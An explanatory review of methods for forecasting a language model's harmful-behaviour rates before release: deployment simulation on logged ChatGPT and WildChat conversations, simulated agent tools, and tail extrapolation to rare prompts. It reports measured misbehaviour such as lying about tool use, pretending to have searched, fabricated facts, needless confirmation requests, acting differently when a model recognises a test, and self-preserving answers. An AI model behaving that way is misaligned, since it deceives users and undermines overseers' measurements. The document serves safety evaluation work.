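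Chen, Razin and colleagues found that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. Their test tasks included two safety datasets, but they averaged those results with scores for maths and other skills. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions, supervised fine-tuning lowered average accuracy on the other tasks by 38.5 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 0.2. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases. They attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to its use of the current model's own replies, which fits the experiment with self-generated answers.

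Two studies come closer to measuring both quantities. *DataShield* (2026) ranks harmless training examples by how much they are likely to weaken safety. When a model was trained on the low-risk examples, its token predictions on harmful requests stayed close to the original model's. *SafeCOMM* (2025) compares models whose refusals weakened after training on telecoms data with versions that never had safety training. The two groups differed strongly in the first few tokens and then quickly converged, which suggests that much of the remaining safety lay in how a reply began. An average over 500 tokens would hide most of that difference.

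Both studies report distances token by token. The search found no study that reports both the KL divergence of whole replies and the change in harm rate on the same prompts. A test of the KL bound would need both. An experiment like Kaczér and colleagues' could provide them with little extra work, because likelihood ratios can be calculated for answers that a judge has already scored.

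## Replaying logged conversations through the new model

A developer who can't measure how far B has moved from A can still use old data by running B on the logged prompts. This supplies the missing replies, but the log may still lack some of B's contexts, where a context is a conversation up to and including the user message that the model has to answer.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They tested it at OpenAI with ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

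### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Grade the replies. The share that falls in each category of misbehaviour is the forecast for that category.
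5. After release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which about 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results don't cover these. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or unsafe advice on self-harm, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as lying about the use of tools. GPT-5 graded both the pre-release and post-release replies, so harm that it fails to detect is missing from both sets of results.

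Only the last reply in each conversation is new. If B would have handled the earlier turns differently, it would never have reached the simulated conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

Real conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test. A model that recognises one may behave better than usual, which would make its measured harm rate too low. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for standard evaluations.

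### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but they did not look at the production results until the next day.

The researchers compared the method with two simpler ones. The first tests the new model on "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI includes such tests in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The second method assumes that each rate stays the same as for the previous model.

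Deployment simulation was better than challenging prompts at predicting whether harmful content would become more or less common. Across three releases, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for challenging prompts. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties on extremist content, where they drew no unsafe replies from either model. Developers don't know in advance which rates will change a lot, so accuracy over all 27 rates matters too. On that measure, the simulation was right 20 times and challenging prompts 16 times.

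The direction of a change is easier to predict than the level of a rate, because an error common to both simulated rates cancels out when they are compared. For harassment, simulated rates rose from 27.5 to 38.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while real rates rose from 32.0 to 70.4. The simulation correctly predicted an increase, but its forecast for GPT-5.1 was just over half the real rate.

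The evidence on levels is more mixed. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Over 60 pairs of category and release, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, any method that reflects which kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others will get a high correlation. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, compared with about 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

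In the registered test, the simulation did better than assuming the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. If the simulation had no real advantage, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about two-thirds of the time (p = 0.66). An earlier version of the analysis favoured the simulation more, partly because it used 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7 for one of the previous model's rates. The researchers found and corrected this mistake after seeing the results.

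The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production | Production rate divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
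| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 0.8 |

The simulation was most useful for lying about tools, which became three times as common. It did worst on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast rate was far below GPT-5.2's, but the behaviour became about three times as common.

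Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues report that their audit would have found it before that release, and they know of no other significant new misbehaviour in these conversations. After GPT-5.4's release, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and again found nothing new. If there are at most ten new kinds of misbehaviour, and the audit finds every kind that occurs at least ten times, then with 95% confidence none occurs in more than about 0.003% of replies. This is an upper bound, but it relies on replies GPT-5.4 gave after release. There is also very little evidence that the audit finds every such kind, since calculator hacking was the only new behaviour available to test it and was fairly common.

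### Errors from the environment and from the contexts

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service or because the new model's users start different conversations. To separate these causes, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on contexts from its own production traffic. Apart from chance, any difference between these replies and its production replies comes from the environment, meaning the software and tools around the model. Comparing the same simulated replies with those GPT-5.4 gave to contexts from GPT-5.2's traffic shows the effect of the contexts.

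The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the sampling software and the production version, which they have since fixed. The two kinds of error can also cancel, so a forecast can be right by luck if the environment halves a rate and the old contexts double it.

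The small context error supports reusing old conversations, but these releases were of the same product and only months apart. Williams and colleagues caution against treating their results as evidence about large changes in what a model can do. If B gains a tool that A never had, a worst-case bound still has to count every conversation in which B uses it as harmful.

The exact wording of a single request can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the target. For one question about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B's chance of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. This was the most harmful of 25 versions, so most rewordings have less effect. An average over hundreds of thousands of real messages can stay fairly stable even if some individual rates change this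 much, as long as people keep wording their requests in similar ways.

Rates also changed while a single model was in use. In the median category, they varied more from week to week than from one release to the next, although system prompt updates may explain part of this. The researchers had drawn contexts from a long period and now think the most recent conversations might work better. The weekly variation also matters to a developer with a fixed limit on harm, because a forecast can be right for the first week and too low for the fourth.

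### Agents whose tools need simulating

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, so the developer can't just replay the conversation. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the company's Codex agent.

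The simulator worked much better when the researchers gave it the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. They showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

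A convincing simulation may still give the wrong harm rate, for example if the simulator never produces the rare error message that leads an agent to misbehave. The researchers therefore also compared misbehaviour rates, and GPT-5.4's rates in simulated runs were close to those in real ones. The original run also helps the simulator less when the new agent takes a very different path.

OpenAI has kept using the method. Its system card for GPT-5.6 includes forecasts of changes in harmful content, and its card for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

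### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share their chats. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

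This comparison also gives a rough idea of how much old contexts reduce accuracy. The WildChat conversations were two to three years old and came from a different service, yet the average error grew by less than half. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study with two more models, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

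WildChat did much worse on behaviour involving tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report that raw errors for six such categories were about 37 times as large as for the others. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the average factor of 3.6 they give for all misalignment categories, unless a few very rare behaviours dominate the raw figure. But the pattern is plausible, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and contained little resembling an agent's work.

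### Multiplying by the worst past error

Forecasts from deployment simulation are as likely to be too low as too high unless someone deliberately raises them. For GPT-5.4, the real rate was above the forecast in 12 of the 20 categories. A developer who wants a cautious figure could multiply every forecast by the worst past error, a factor of about 21.

In the running example, suppose B answers 100,000 logged prompts and graders find no harm. The rule of three bounds its harm rate on those prompts at 0.003%, and multiplying by 21 gives 0.063%. This is well below a tolerance of 1% but above one of 0.01%. The worst-case bound from A's replies is as low as 0.063% only if B's unsupported mass is at most 0.06%.

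Applying the same multiplication to the real forecasts for GPT-5.4 raises the extremism rate from 1.3 to 27 per 100,000 replies and the hate rate from 25.1 to 527, or about 0.5%. The cautious figure is below 1% in 15 of the 20 categories. The highest, for presenting uncertain information as certain, is about 7%. None is below 0.01%, because that would require a forecast of at most 0.48 per 100,000, and the lowest forecast was 1.3.

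These figures are informative, but they are not guaranteed to hold. The multiplier depends on a single category, calculator hacking. Without it, the worst underestimate for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of 3.5, and a developer would have chosen a multiplier one-sixth as large.

We can test the rule by applying it one release earlier. In the nine content categories with published forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the worst underestimate was for violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.2's real rate was 4.0 times the forecast. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecasts by 4 would have given figures at least as high as the real rates in 19 of the 20 categories. The exception was calculator hacking, whose real rate was five times the multiplied forecast.

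The worst past error does give a probability if the error for a new category is as likely as any of the 20 old ones to be the largest. The chance that it exceeds them all is then 1 in 21, or just under 5%, so the cautious figure holds with about 95% confidence for that one category. But a new release has 20 categories. Under the same condition, the largest of all 40 errors is equally likely to be old or new, so there is a 50% chance that at least one cautious figure is too low.

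The condition is doubtful. OpenAI has repaired the software that probably caused the worst error, so future errors should be smaller, although a new tool or a new group of users could make them larger. Errors within one release may also share a cause, so 20 categories may amount to far fewer than 20 independent tests. A developer can gather better evidence by publishing forecasts for each release and recording how often the cautious figures fail.

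### Extrapolating to the worst prompts in a large deployment

Replaying conversations can't reveal failures too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, but it would occur many times in a service that handles billions of messages.

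Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks from much smaller tests. They use the probability p that the model's reply to a prompt shows the behaviour. This probability can be informative even if every sampled reply is harmless, because a prompt with a 1% chance of success is much closer to working than one with a chance of 1 in a billion. The method then works as follows:

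1. Estimate p for every test prompt.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all prompts would score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 prompts, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
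5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of prompts in deployment, and convert the score there back to a probability.

Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts gives the first two rows of this table. The line then gives the other two.

| How rare the prompt is | −ln p | Chance of a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |
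| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |

Here −ln p halves each time the prompts become ten times rarer. No prompt in the test had more than about a 2% chance of producing harm, but the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is a 37% chance.

This method needs more than a log of grades. A's 100,000 replies all have a grade of 0, so the grades don't show which prompts came close to causing harm. The shape of the tail also depends on the model, so the developer would have to estimate the probabilities for B.

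Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and they measured how likely several Claude models were to reply with one specific harmful sentence. This takes much less computation than sampling replies, but it doesn't count replies that give the same information in other words. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

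Over all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

In a smaller test, the researchers sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word, such as an ingredient. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any prompt's chance of success would exceed 50%. The researchers also forecast whether some system prompts would make a model choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in the highest probability was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve.

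The method relies on three assumptions. The test and deployment prompts must come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the distributions differ. The highest scores must continue along the same straight line far beyond the test. This holds for distributions whose extremes behave in a particular way, known as a Gumbel tail, but not for every distribution. The test must also contain the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in 10,000 uses a new trick that nearly always works, a test of 900 prompts will probably miss it, and the line will describe only the ordinary prompts.

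### Later tests of the extrapolation

Angell and colleagues replaced the single harmful sentence with their estimates of the chance of any harmful reply. They randomly split 7,725 reworded harmful requests into a 30% test set and a 70% deployment set. Results from the test set reliably predicted how likely the deployment set was to contain a prompt above a given level of risk. This was an easy case because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set and, with 25 versions of each request, nearly every deployment prompt had another version in the test set.

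*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports a harder test, using real messages labelled toxic in WildChat. The test measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 messages put the probability for the worst of 2,050 about 60 times too low.

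They trace the errors to three sources. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, a line fitted to only ten scores will vary by chance, and with the usual way of estimating each score's rarity, this makes the forecast slightly too high on average. A curved tail can make the forecast too high or too low. If the test is missing a rare, dangerous kind of prompt, the forecast will be too low, and no method that uses only the ordinary prompts can correct for that.

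Schwarzer and Niekum therefore keep the forecasting method and instead fine-tune the model so that a line through the highest scores in a small set of prompts predicts the highest scores in a larger one. In a game where a small model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold and made the worst leaks far less likely. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the toxic messages 3.2-fold and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

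The password score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could lower it by leaking the password later. The researchers checked longer replies from a larger model and found no leaks in 8,064 attempts after training, compared with 388 before. The training needs scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts, so it saves effort mainly for developers who will later make many forecasts from small tests.
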